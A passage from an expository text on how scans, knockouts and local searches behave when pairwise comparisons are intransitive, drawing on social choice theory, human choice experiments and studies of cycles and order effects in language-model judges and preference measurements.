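But a single scan can miss the maximal option. Suppose a reader is choosing among a biography *b*, a family saga *f* and a horror novel *h*. She prefers the biography to the saga because it is the better book about families, and the saga to the horror novel because it is the better work of fiction. She cannot rank the biography against the horror novel. Her preferences contain no cycle, and the biography is the only book that nothing beats.

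Suppose she sees them in the order *h*, *b*, *f*. She picks up the horror novel, keeps it when she sees the biography because she cannot rank the two, and then swaps it for the saga. She leaves with the saga, although she has already seen the biography and prefers it.

She could avoid this by going through the shelf again until a whole pass leaves her with the same book. On the second pass she swaps the saga for the biography, and on the third she keeps it. In general this takes at most *n* passes, because on every pass except the last she ends up with an option she has not held before. If she remembers her earlier answers, she needs at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. But she can no longer throw an option away and forget about it, which is the main advantage of a scan.

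### Transitive strict preference

A single-pass scan that never revisits rejected options returns a maximal option from every finite set, in every order, if and only if strict preference is transitive, meaning that whenever *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, *x* also beats *z*. Ties and unranked pairs need not be transitive. Economists call this condition quasi-transitivity. It is weaker than full transitivity but stronger than the absence of cycles.

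To prove this, suppose first that strict preference is transitive and that the scan ends with *w*. Each option the searcher held beat the one before it, so *w* beats every option she held earlier. We still need to check whether any other option *x* in the list could beat *w*.

1. If *x* came after *w*, the searcher compared the two and kept *w*, so *x* does not beat *w*.
2. If *x* came before *w* and the searcher held it for a time, then *w* beats *x*.
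3. If *x* came before *w* and she never held it, then *x* failed to beat some option *g* that she was holding. But *w* beats *g*, so if *x* beat *w*, transitivity would mean that *x* beat *g* as well.

Nothing in the list therefore beats *w*.

Conversely, suppose strict preference is not transitive, so that for some options the searcher prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, but not *x* to *z*. If the searcher sees them in the order *z*, *x*, *y*, they keep *z* when *x* comes up and then swap *z* for *y*. The scan returns *y*, even though the searcher prefers *x* to *y*. This is what happened with the three books.

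The condition allows for some reluctance to switch. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) describes a searcher who adds a bonus *s*(*y*) to the value *u*(*y*) of the option *y* he holds, and switches to *x* only if *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + *s*(*y*). A tenant who moves only to a clearly better flat behaves this way. If *x* can displace *y*, and *y* can displace *z*, then *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) > *u*(*z*) + *s*(*z*), so *x* can displace *z* too. Whatever order the flats come in, the tenant ends up with one that may not be the best, but no other on the list is better by more than the bonus.

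Knockouts do not have the same guarantee. Suppose three of the coffee drinker's cups hold 0, 60 and 120 grains of sugar, and she can taste only differences of 100 grains or more. She prefers the unsweetened cup to the 120-grain cup, and the other two pairs tie. Her strict preference is transitive, so a scan is safe. In the order 120, 60, 0, the scan keeps the 120-grain cup after it ties with the 60-grain cup, then replaces it with the unsweetened one.

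Now the first cup, the 120-grain one, has a bye while the other two play, and ties go to the cup listed first. The 60-grain cup ties with the unsweetened one and goes through. In the final it ties with the 120-grain cup, which wins because it is listed first. The knockout has returned a cup that she likes less than the unsweetened one, because the unsweetened cup was the only one that could beat it and had already gone out on a tie.

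### Path independence

The two procedures gave different results because the knockout divided the list. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied the condition under which such divisions make no difference. Let *f*(*A*) be the set of options that a procedure selects from a set *A*. The procedure is path independent if

*f*(*A* ∪ *B*) = *f*(*f*(*A*) ∪ *B*)

for any two sets *A* and *B*. A committee with this property could draw up a shortlist from the applications that arrived in May, add the ones that arrived in June, and make the same selection as if it had considered them all together.

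Rubinstein and Salant adapt the condition to procedures that pick a single option from a list. Their version requires that splitting the list in two, choosing from each part and then choosing between the two winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring that deleting an unchosen option never changes the choice.

They also prove that a procedure satisfies these conditions only if it follows a complete and transitive ranking. The procedure must choose one of the top-ranked options in the list, and among tied options it must consistently take either the first or the last. For example, an employer might grade all the candidates and hire whichever of the best came first.

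Suppose the procedure picks *a* from *a* and *b*, and *b* from *b* and *c*, in either order. It must then pick *a* from the list *a*, *b*, *c*, because it can first choose *b* over *c* and then *a* over *b*. Deleting *b* cannot change the choice, so it also picks *a* from the list *a*, *c*. The same argument works for the reverse order. Strict preference is therefore transitive, and similar arguments cover ties.

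Full transitivity also matters when the search doesn't split the list. With the same three cups, a scan returns the unsweetened cup if it starts there and the 60-grain cup if it starts there instead. These two cups tie, as any two maximal options must if the comparator is complete. But they are not interchangeable, because the drinker prefers the unsweetened cup, and not the 60-grain cup, to the one with 120 grains.

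If the comparator is complete and transitive, tied options compare alike with every other option, so it doesn't matter which of them the scan returns. No weaker condition guarantees this for every finite set, provided that unranked pairs count as ties, as they do in the scan. When two options tie, a scan of that pair returns whichever comes first, so the results are interchangeable only if the two compare alike with every third option. This requirement makes ties transitive. It also rules out *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* with *x* and *z* tied, because *x* and *z* compare differently with *y*. The only other way to violate transitivity is a cycle of three, which is ruled out because a scan of it returns whichever option comes last.

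A searcher who can hold more than one option needs less consistency. If she keeps a shortlist of every option not yet beaten, and her strict preferences are transitive, she ends up with the same shortlist whatever order the options come in. This is because maximal options, which no other option beats, never leave the shortlist, and every other option loses to at least one of them. With the three cups, she always ends up with the 0-grain and 60-grain cups.

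The absence of cycles is not enough for this. If the reader sees the biography and the saga first, she drops the saga, the only book that beats the horror novel. When the horror novel arrives, she therefore keeps it alongside the biography. If she had considered all three together, she would have kept only the biography.

A path-independent selection also need not come from a comparator. *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* gives the example of keeping the largest and smallest items of any set, as a shopper might keep the cheapest and most expensive wines. This rule is path independent, but the shopper keeps both wines whenever there are only two, so pairwise comparisons would never lead her to drop a wine priced between two others. *Stable and metastable contract networks* (2022) recounts a theorem of Aizerman and Malishevski that any path-independent procedure on a finite set works similarly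 if it always selects something: it selects the top option of each of several strict rankings.

### When local search halts

A local search halts on a finite set if the comparator is transitive, but this is more than it needs. Call a move from an option to a better neighbour an improvement step. On a finite set, three statements are equivalent:

1. The search halts from every start, whichever better neighbours it picks.
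2. The improvement steps contain no cycle.
3. There is a score that rises with every improvement step.

The first statement implies the second because a search could go round a cycle forever. The second implies the third because, if there are no cycles, we can score each option as minus the length of the longest chain of improvement steps that starts from it. That length is finite, since no chain visits an option twice. If a step leads from *x* to *y*, the longest chain from *x* is at least one step longer than the longest chain from *y*, so *y* has the higher score. The third implies the first because, if a score rises with every step, the search never returns to an earlier option, so it halts.

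Monderer and Shapley published this equivalence for games in 1996. In a game, an option is a combination of strategies, one for each player, and an improvement step is a change by one player that raises her own payoff. Milchtaich (2026) proves the equivalence with the longest-chain score in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, and also credits Kukushkin. Game theorists call such a score a generalized ordinal potential. It need not match any player's payoff, since a step that raises one player's payoff may lower everyone else's.

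The existence of a score is therefore weaker evidence of a goal than it may seem. Suppose the four plans are in a row, A, B, C, D, and the search can move only between neighbours. B beats A, C beats B and D beats C, so the search moves from A to D and halts there. The longest-chain scores are −3 for A, −2 for B, −1 for C and 0 for D. The score ranks D highest and A lowest, although A beats D on all three criteria. The search never compares A with D, so the score doesn't have to match the comparator's verdict on them. If D and A also become neighbours, A beating D completes a cycle, so no score exists and the search never halts.

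The score is not unique either. Suppose a baker's improvement steps lead from one sponge cake to a second, and along a series of four brownies, with no step between a sponge and a brownie. The longest-chain score gives the second sponge 0 and the third brownie −1. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (2015) uses another score from the literature, which counts the chains of improvement steps that end at an option, including the option alone as a chain. This gives the second sponge 2 and the third brownie 3. Both scores rise with every improvement step, but they rank the two cakes in opposite orders.

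Any other arrangement that respects the steps is equally good. *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* (2009) points out that one can list the options so that every step leads to a later one, and use their positions as scores. All the sponges could come before all the brownies, or after them.

If every option is a neighbour of every other, the score must agree with all the comparator's strict preferences, but not necessarily with its ties. According to *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025), Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 when a complete and transitive ordering can keep both the strict preferences and the ties. Such an ordering exists if and only if no chain of options returns to its start with each option at least as good as the next and at least one strictly better than the next.

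The coffee drinker fails this test because the 120-grain cup ties with the 60-grain cup, which ties with the unsweetened cup, which beats the 120-grain cup. The reader passes it because the ranking biography, saga, horror novel keeps both her strict preferences and only adds an order for the pair she could not rank. So having an ordering that fits is neither necessary nor sufficient for a comparator to be good enough for a scan.

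A search can halt even if the improvement steps contain a cycle, as long as a step leads out of it. Suppose *x* leads to *y*, *y* leads to *z*, and *z* leads either back to *x* or to *w*, which has no better neighbour. A search that always goes from *z* to *x* runs forever, but one that chooses between *x* and *w* with a fair coin has an even chance of leaving the cycle on each round, so it halts with probability 1.

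Milchtaich calls a game weakly acyclic if, from every combination of strategies, some chain of improvement steps ends. The matching score is minus the length of the shortest such chain, and it rises along at least one available step but not necessarily all of them. Finite games in which players take turns and can see all earlier moves are weakly acyclic, although in some of them even moves to a player's best reply can form a cycle. If all four plans are neighbours, choosing at random would not help, because every plan has a better neighbour and the search has nowhere to stop.

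### Scans and knockouts on the four plans

A scan of the four plans always halts, but any of them can win:

| Order of the scan | Plan held after each plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | D |
| C, B, A, D | C, C, A, A | A |
| D, C, B, A | D, D, B, B | B |
| A, B, D, C | A, B, B, C | C |

The first row shows the worst case. The searcher begins with A and ends with D, which is worse than A on every criterion, even though each swap was an improvement on two of the three criteria. Of the 24 possible orders, ten return B, six return A, six return C and two return D.

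The last plan in the list wins 18 times out of 24, whereas with a consistent ranking it would win six times. *List-rationalizable choice* (Yildiz, 2016) describes a similar recency effect when the comparisons are random. If a listener goes through three recordings one by one, and is equally likely to prefer either of any two, she ends up with the last one half the time and with each of the others a quarter of the time.

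She may not notice this while searching. Yildiz cites an experiment by Liu and Simonson in which people chose among ten products. Of those who compared the products one after another, 45% were willing to buy the one they chose, versus 34% of those who saw all ten together.

Someone else might be able to detect it from her choices. Suppose a searcher who always follows the same list picks D from all four plans, but picks A when only A and D are available. Then D must come after A in her list, because otherwise D would have lost to A when she reached it. Yildiz proves that a set of choices could have come from a scan of a fixed list exactly when inferences of this kind never form a cycle. The comparisons can be inconsistent to any degree, and the only ordering that the choices reveal may be the order in which she considers the options.

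A balanced knockout does somewhat better on the four plans. There are only three ways to pair them in the first round:

- If A meets B and C meets D, then B and D go through, and B wins.
- If A meets C and B meets D, then A and B go through, and B wins.
- If A meets D and B meets C, then A and C go through, and A wins.

C and D can never win, because each beats only one other plan and the champion has to win two matches. This protection against a poor winner weakens as the list grows. The champion of a balanced knockout with 1,024 options has to beat only ten of them, and it may lose to all the rest if compared with them.

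### The top cycle

If the comparator always names a winner, the options a scan can return are those in the top cycle, the smallest non-empty set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. The four plans form a single cycle, so the top cycle contains all of them.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller showed that a scan can return any member of the top cycle, depending on the order in which the options come up, and nothing outside it. The result is always a member because the first member to come up displaces any outsider the searcher is holding, and after that only another member can displace it. The same reasoning shows that the champion of a knockout always belongs to the top cycle.

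For the other half, a chain of victories leads from any member *x* of the top cycle to every other option. If no chain from *x* reached some options, each of those would beat *x* and everything *x* can reach. The top cycle, as the smallest set whose members beat everything outside it, would then lie entirely among the unreached options and exclude *x*, which contradicts the choice of *x*.

*x* wins if the searcher scans the options in order of how many victories it takes to reach them from *x*, with the farthest first and *x* last. Every option three victories away loses to at least one that is two away, so once she has scanned all the options two away, she is holding one of them. In the same way, she ends up holding an option that *x* beats directly, and *x* then beats it. For D, the chain is D over C, C over B and B over A, which gives the order A, B, C, D.

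Even with an inconsistent comparator, a scan is therefore guaranteed to rule out every option outside the top cycle. This guarantee is more useful when the top cycle is small. With 1,000 options, the scan rules out 997 if the top cycle has three members, but none if it contains all 1,000.

Finding out which of these is true can take many comparisons. Dey proves that identifying the top cycle takes on the order of *n*² comparisons in the worst case, about as many as comparing every pair. If the top cycle has at most *k* members, his method needs only on the order of *nk* log *n*, which is far fewer when *k* is small.

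### Majority comparisons in a continuous space

If one person sets the order of a scan and others make the comparisons, the person who sets the order has power over the result. Legislatures often work this way. Members vote on a first proposal against the current policy, then on a second proposal against the winner, and so on. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) recounts Richard McKelvey's observation that if voters choose the policy they prefer in each pair, without thinking ahead to later votes, the person who sets the agenda can use a cycle in the majority's preferences to get her favourite policy.

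McKelvey's 1976 theorem covers options that are points in a space of two or more dimensions. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two options is closer to it, and the majority decides. Unless there is a point that no other beats, a chain of majority victories leads from any point to any other, so the top cycle is the entire space.

A small example shows the mechanism. Three villages of equal size lie at P = (0, 0), Q = (10, 0) and R = (0, 10), measured in kilometres, and they vote on where to build a hospital. Each village wants it as close as possible. The three lines that connect the villages have no point in common, so any site is off at least one of them. Moving the hospital straight towards that line brings it closer to the villages at both ends. These villages also prefer a site on the far side of the line, as long as it is nearer to the line than the old site was.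 Someone proposing sites can therefore make the hospital jump back and forth across the lines:

| Site | Distance from P | Distance from Q | Distance from R | Villages that prefer it to the previous site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 km | 7.6 km | 7.6 km | Starting point |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 km | 7.2 km | 7.2 km | Q and R |
| (6, −5) | 7.8 km | 6.4 km | 16.2 km | P and Q |
| (14, 3) | 14.3 km | 5.0 km | 15.7 km | Q and R |
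| (−13, 3) | 13.3 km | 23.2 km | 14.8 km | P and R |

After four votes, each won by a majority, the hospital is much farther from every village than at the start. All three would vote to move it back to (3, 3), which would complete the cycle. More jumps of the same kind can take it as far away as the proposer likes.

The theorem shows that such a route exists, but a search may not follow it. In this example, someone picked each site to exploit the previous vote. If the proposals were random points on a large map, most of the distant ones would lose to a site among the villages, since all three villages would vote against them. The search would still never settle, because some site always beats the current one, but it would usually stay within a much smaller area.

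## Why comparisons form cycles, and how often they do

The protection a scan gives depends on the size of the top cycle, so the causes and frequency of cycles matter. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, names two conditions that lead to cycles: judging options on several criteria, and failing to tell similar options apart. Cycles can also arise when someone compares uncertain outcomes by asking which is more likely to turn out better.

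### Deciding by a majority of criteria

The majority rule for the four plans produces cycles because a different group of criteria forms the majority each time. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns*, looked for the same effect in individual people. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
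|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X is ahead of Y on intelligence and money, Y is ahead of Z on intelligence and looks, and Z is ahead of X on looks and money. A student who prefers whichever partner is ahead on more criteria will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which is a cycle. Adding up points avoids the cycle, because any fixed system of points gives each partner a total, and totals are transitive. For example, if the best partner on each criterion gets three points, the second gets two and the last gets one, all three partners tie with six points.

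Seventeen students (27%) chose in the cycle that the majority rule predicts, and none chose in the opposite one. Students who answered at random would have produced cycles almost as often, 25% of the time, because three pairwise choices have eight possible results and two of them are cycles. But random cycles would go in both directions. If each of the 17 had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 17 going the same way would have been 1 in 65,536.

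Of the 38 students who chose X over Y and Y over Z, 17 chose Z over X. That is close to half, so another possible explanation is that they found X and Z equally attractive and guessed. May asked each question only once, so we can't tell from his results whether they firmly preferred Z or guessed. Either way, those students were not following a transitive ranking, which would have put X above Z.

### Ignoring small differences

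The coffee drinker ignores differences too small to taste. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce introduced the semiorder to describe comparators like her. A semiorder has a score *u* and a threshold *δ*, and A beats B exactly when *u*(A) > *u*(B) + *δ*. If A beats B and B beats C, then A is ahead of C by more than 2*δ*, so A beats C too. Strict preference is therefore transitive, though ties are not.

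Every semiorder meets two further conditions:

- If A beats B and C beats D, then A beats D or C beats B.
- If A beats B and B beats C, then for any other option D, A beats D or D beats C.

The first condition holds because the gap between A and B plus the gap between C and D equals the gap between A and D plus the gap between C and B. The first two gaps add up to more than 2*δ*, so at least one of the other two must exceed *δ*. The second condition has a similar proof. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes showed in 1958 that, on a finite set, any comparator that meets both conditions and never ranks an option above itself has a score and a threshold of this kind.

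A scan is safe with such a comparator, but a local search can still do badly. Suppose the drinker can taste only differences of 100 grains or more, and the search starts from a cup with 120 grains. If the search changes the sugar by one grain at a time, both neighbours tie with the current cup, so it halts immediately, although she would prefer her coffee unsweetened. Steps of 60 grains fail for the same reason. Steps of 100 grains take the search from 120 to 20, where it halts.

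The drinker can't taste the difference between 20 grains and none, but comparing each with a third cup can show which she likes better. She prefers the unsweetened cup to one with 110 grains, but the 20-grain cup ties with the 110-grain cup. A search can therefore detect differences smaller than the threshold by comparing both candidates with a third option.

Letting the search move to neighbours that tie would be a risky way to solve the problem. The search could then start from the unsweetened cup and add one grain of sugar at a time until the coffee was undrinkable, without the drinker ever objecting to a step.

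A threshold can also produce cycles if the comparator uses a second criterion whenever the first difference is too small. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied this rule, which he called a lexicographic semiorder, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). His experiment used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| *b* | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
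| *c* | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose someone chooses the gamble with the better chance of winning if the chances differ by more than 3/24, and otherwise the one with the bigger prize. Then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d* and *d* beats *e*, each because its prize is bigger. But *e* beats *a*, because its chance is better by 4/24. The cycle forms because the person ignores the small difference in chance at each step, and together these differences exceed 3/24.

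A scan in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* returns *e*, which has the highest average winnings. In the reverse order it returns *a*, which has the lowest.

Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle instead of numbers, so that neighbouring gambles looked nearly the same. He tested 18 students in a first session and kept eight whose answers suggested the pattern he was looking for. Each of the eight then chose between every pair 20 times. Most tended to choose the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart. The experiment is evidence that some people choose this way, but it can't tell us how many do, because Tversky selected participants who seemed to show the pattern.

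### Comparing uncertain outcomes

The statistician Bradley Efron designed four dice that form a cycle even though the comparisons involve no error and no thresholds:

| Die | Faces | Average | How it beats the next die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 | It beats B whenever it rolls a 4 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | It beats C whenever C rolls a 2 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 | It beats D if it rolls a 6, or if it rolls a 2 and D rolls a 1 |
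| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | It beats A if it rolls a 5, or if it rolls a 1 and A rolls a 0 |

Each die beats the next with probability 2/3, and D beats A with the same probability. For example, C beats D whenever C rolls a 6, which has probability 1/3. C also wins when it rolls a 2 and D rolls a 1, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

C has the highest average, B and D tie for second, and A has the lowest, so someone who always prefers the die with the higher average has transitive preferences. Preferences form a cycle when someone instead prefers the die that is more likely to win. That person prefers B to C because B wins two rolls out of three, even though C wins by three points when it wins and loses by only one when it loses.

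Klimenko proves a general version of this. Averaging the differences between the members of two groups of numbers gives the difference between the groups' averages, so comparing groups this way is transitive. If one instead counts only which member of each pair is larger, the groups can form a cycle, even though comparisons between individual numbers are transitive.

The dice are another case of majority rule, like four candidates in an election with 1,296 voters. If someone rolls all four dice together, there are 1,296 equally likely results, and each one ranks the dice without ties because no two dice have a number in common. A ranks above B in 864 of the results, B above C in 864, and so on.

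Accurate information does not prevent cycles of this kind. Accurate comparisons of Dey's drugs could not form a cycle, because each drug has a single cure rate. But if doctors asked which of two drugs would probably give a patient more extra months of life, the answers could form a cycle even if the doctors knew every drug's exact effects.

### Telling a cycle from noise

Careless answers will sometimes make a person with a consistent ranking appear to have a cycle. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C and each answer is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The answers form a cycle if only the answer about A and C is wrong, which has probability *e*(1 − *e*)². They also form one if that answer is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability *e*²(1 − *e*). The total is *e*(1 − *e*). An error rate of 10% produces cycles 9% of the time, and pure guessing produces them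 25% of the time.

Researchers try to distinguish real cycles from those caused by mistakes by asking the same question repeatedly. Let *P*(A, B) be the probability that the comparator chooses A over B. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) defines A as beating B if this probability is above ½. If the comparator chooses A over C only 55% of the time, 20 repetitions still have about a 25% chance of putting C ahead. A single mistake like this can make a consistent ranking look like a cycle.

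Psychologists and economists use two conditions to describe consistency in such probabilities. Both apply when *P*(A, B) and *P*(B, C) are at least ½:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | *P*(A, C) is at least ½ |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | *P*(A, C) is at least as large as both *P*(A, B) and *P*(B, C) |

The weak condition means that the comparator's usual verdicts are transitive. The strong condition holds if every option has a score and each comparison adds the same kind of random noise to both scores. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A leads C by at least as much as it leads B, so noise is no more likely to reverse the verdict between A and C than the one between A and B.

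A comparator can violate strong transitivity without having a cycle. Suppose a teacher compares three essays. A is slightly better than B, and she always notices because both are typed. C is a little worse than both, but its handwriting is so bad that she can hardly judge it. She might choose A over B every time, B over C 54% of the time and A over C 58% of the time. Strong transitivity would require her to choose A over C every time, and she doesn't because C is hard to judge. Her usual choices still follow the ranking A, B, C, so they contain no cycle.

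A person can also fail the weak condition while having a transitive ranking at every moment. Suppose a diner has three moods, each on a third of evenings:

| Mood | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
| Tired | Pasta | Soup | Curry |
| Cold | Soup | Curry | Pasta |

Over many evenings, a person might choose curry over pasta, pasta over soup, and soup over curry, each two thirds of the time. Their more frequent choices form a cycle, even though their preferences on any single evening do not.

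Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that many apparent cycles in experiments could have this explanation. They tested whether the choices could have come from a changing mixture of transitive rankings. With three options, any single ranking agrees with at most two of the verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any mixture of rankings their probabilities add up to at most 2. If the diner had followed the cycle 90% of the time on each pair, the total would have been 2.7, and no mixture of moods could have explained it.

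They re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that much of the data was consistent with such mixtures. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers using suitable models of variable choice have also found transitivity in human decisions, including moral ones, and in animals.

Still, a mixture of rankings can fit the choices without having produced them. Someone who switched at random between a cycle and its reverse would choose each option in a pair half the time, as would someone who switched between a ranking and its reverse, or who tossed a coin. The test cannot tell these cases apart. A good fit therefore means that the experiments don't prove people have cyclic preferences, though people may still have them.

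The result of a search depends on how long a mood lasts. A diner who scans the whole menu in one mood finds the best dish for that evening. If his mood changes between questions, repeating each question and taking the majority answer only makes the cycle more certain to appear.

### Cycles in language models' verdicts

Developers often use language models as comparators, for example to judge which of two answers follows an instruction better. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often such judges violate transitivity. They took answers that three models had given to the same instruction, had a judge compare each pair, and counted the instructions on which the three verdicts were not transitive. They asked for each comparison in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the results. Each row of the table uses one trio of models:

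| Differences in quality within the trio | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Large between first and second, large between second and third | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Large, then small | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Small, then large | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Small, then small | 8.45% | 20.87% |

The rates for GPT-3.5-Turbo are close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce. On more than 96% of instructions, it changed at least one verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, so it was mostly responding to their order. GPT-4-Turbo's rates are much lower. A judge that had a perfect ranking but made independent errors on 4% to 9% of comparisons would have produced about as many cycles, so we can't conclude from the rates alone that GPT-4-Turbo has cyclic preferences.

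The order of the answers also affected GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, and cycles were more common when this effect was larger. Averaging over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer violations than assigning positions at random. Some violations remained even when all three verdicts were the same in both orders. Xu and colleagues attribute these to the judge using different criteria in different comparisons, the mechanism May looked for in his students, but they don't test this explanation directly.

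Changing the instructions to the judge didn't help much. A checklist of things to look for reduced violations slightly. Letting the judge reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but increased violations, and allowing it to declare a tie made both problems worse. *ELSPR* (2025) also reports limited gains from different prompts, and proposes removing non-transitive preferences from the data used to train judges.

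Most of the violations disappear in averages over many instructions. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with one another and found no cycles in their overall win rates, but they did find smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o won equally often against each other, but their win rates against Claude 3 Opus were 72% and 68%. This violates strong but not weak stochastic transitivity.

Even these small inconsistencies affect rankings that compare every model with the same opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the opponent in turn, only 20% of models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. Klimenko proves that ranking options by their results against a fixed reference group always gives a transitive order, but that if the underlying comparisons are not transitive, at least two options must change places for some choice of the group.

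### Model size and the fit to a single score

Larger models seem to be more consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They used 500 outcomes and usually asked each question ten times. They then estimated how often the preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle. The rate fell sharply as the models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest.

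They also fitted a score to each model's choices and used it to predict choices they had held back. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which they take as evidence that the models have coherent values. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four topics: religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case. This is a good fit, but on average about one choice in 18 still went against the score.

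One feature of the original study makes the preferences look more consistent than a search might find them: many of the outcomes are very different from one another. They include receiving ten dollars and an asteroid devastating the Earth, a pair that any sensible comparator would get right. Xu and colleagues found the most cycles among answers of similar quality.

The second is that Mazeika and colleagues average the answers over both orders before looking for cycles. If a model always picks the option labelled A, each option averages 50%, which counts as indifference. They argue that a model with no preference still has to answer, and always picking the same letter is one way to do so. They also show that scores fit the choices much better after averaging. This is reasonable evidence that order effects are concentrated where preferences are weak. But a search that asks each question in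 only one order can't average the answers this way.

Wasson and colleagues examine what averaging can hide. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven moral principles, and asked which was worse. They used six sets of descriptions, ranging from most to least severe, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 verdicts for each model, or 60 sets in total. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer instead of sampling answers.

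In 36 of the 60 sets, the usual verdicts followed a single ranking, so they satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. This test is strict because reversing one of the 21 verdicts in a perfect ranking creates a cycle unless the two principles are next to each other in the ranking, as only six pairs are. If the verdicts were coin tosses, about one set in 416 would pass. The models were therefore far from random, but only eight sets followed a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, and six of those eight came from GPT-5.2.

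Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as worst in one order and second least bad in the other. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had transitive rankings, and these were almost the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set.

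This average shows that a clean ranking can emerge from verdicts that individually follow other rankings or none. It doesn't directly test the method of Mazeika and colleagues, because it covers different descriptions as well as different orders. It also doesn't cover models that reason before answering, because Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off to read the probabilities.

### One ranking or several

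When no single score fits a model's verdicts, several scores together might. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a language model is like a diner with several moods, each with its own ranking of the dishes. They tested seven open models on four tasks: comparing cities by population, comparing isotopes by half-life, comparing jokes by funniness, and choosing whom a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair with four wordings and in both orders.

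Strong stochastic transitivity failed in nearly every case, by more than sampling noise could explain. It still failed when the analysis covered one wording and one order at a time. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

However, comparisons can fail the strong condition without forming a cycle, as with the teacher's essays. Chawla and colleagues present their result as a challenge to single-score models such as the one in *Utility Engineering*. But that model gives each outcome its own amount of noise, so some outcomes can be harder to judge than others, and the model can violate the strong condition while still having a single ranking.

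They also fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's choices. The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains for the half-lives and the car dilemmas. For city populations there was little or no gain, even though the fit gave OLMo 3 7B nearly five effective rankings. The number of rankings in a fit is therefore weak evidence of how many the model has. The mixture also pools choices made under different wordings and orders, which could account for some of the rankings.

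Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures. Only 13 of their 60 sets were consistent with any mixture of rankings, while 36 followed a single usual ranking. After answers were averaged across conditions, four of the five models were consistent with a mixture, including Gemini, which had not been consistent with one in any individual set. For these models, the changing-mood explanation that fits much of the human data seems to depend on this averaging.

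*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single utility measured in money can account for a model's answers to different kinds of question. A model with transitive pairwise choices could still fail this test, because the ratings or prices it gives might not match those choices.

Chawla and colleagues' factual tasks show that cycles can occur even when the correct answer is a number. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes judged Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, to be nearly as large as New York, and sometimes judged it to be one of the smallest cities on the list. Trios that included Denver violated the strong condition 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all trios. Because these errors are tied to particular items, they are not independent, and a majority vote cannot be relied on to correct them.

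### From cycle rates to long searches

A low rate of cycles can still mean a large number of them. A list of 1,000 options contains about 166 million trios, so a rate of 1% would be about 1.7 million cycles. But a scan of the list makes only 999 comparisons, and its result depends much more on where the cycles are than on how many there are. If one option beats all the others, the scan will find it despite any cycles among the rest.

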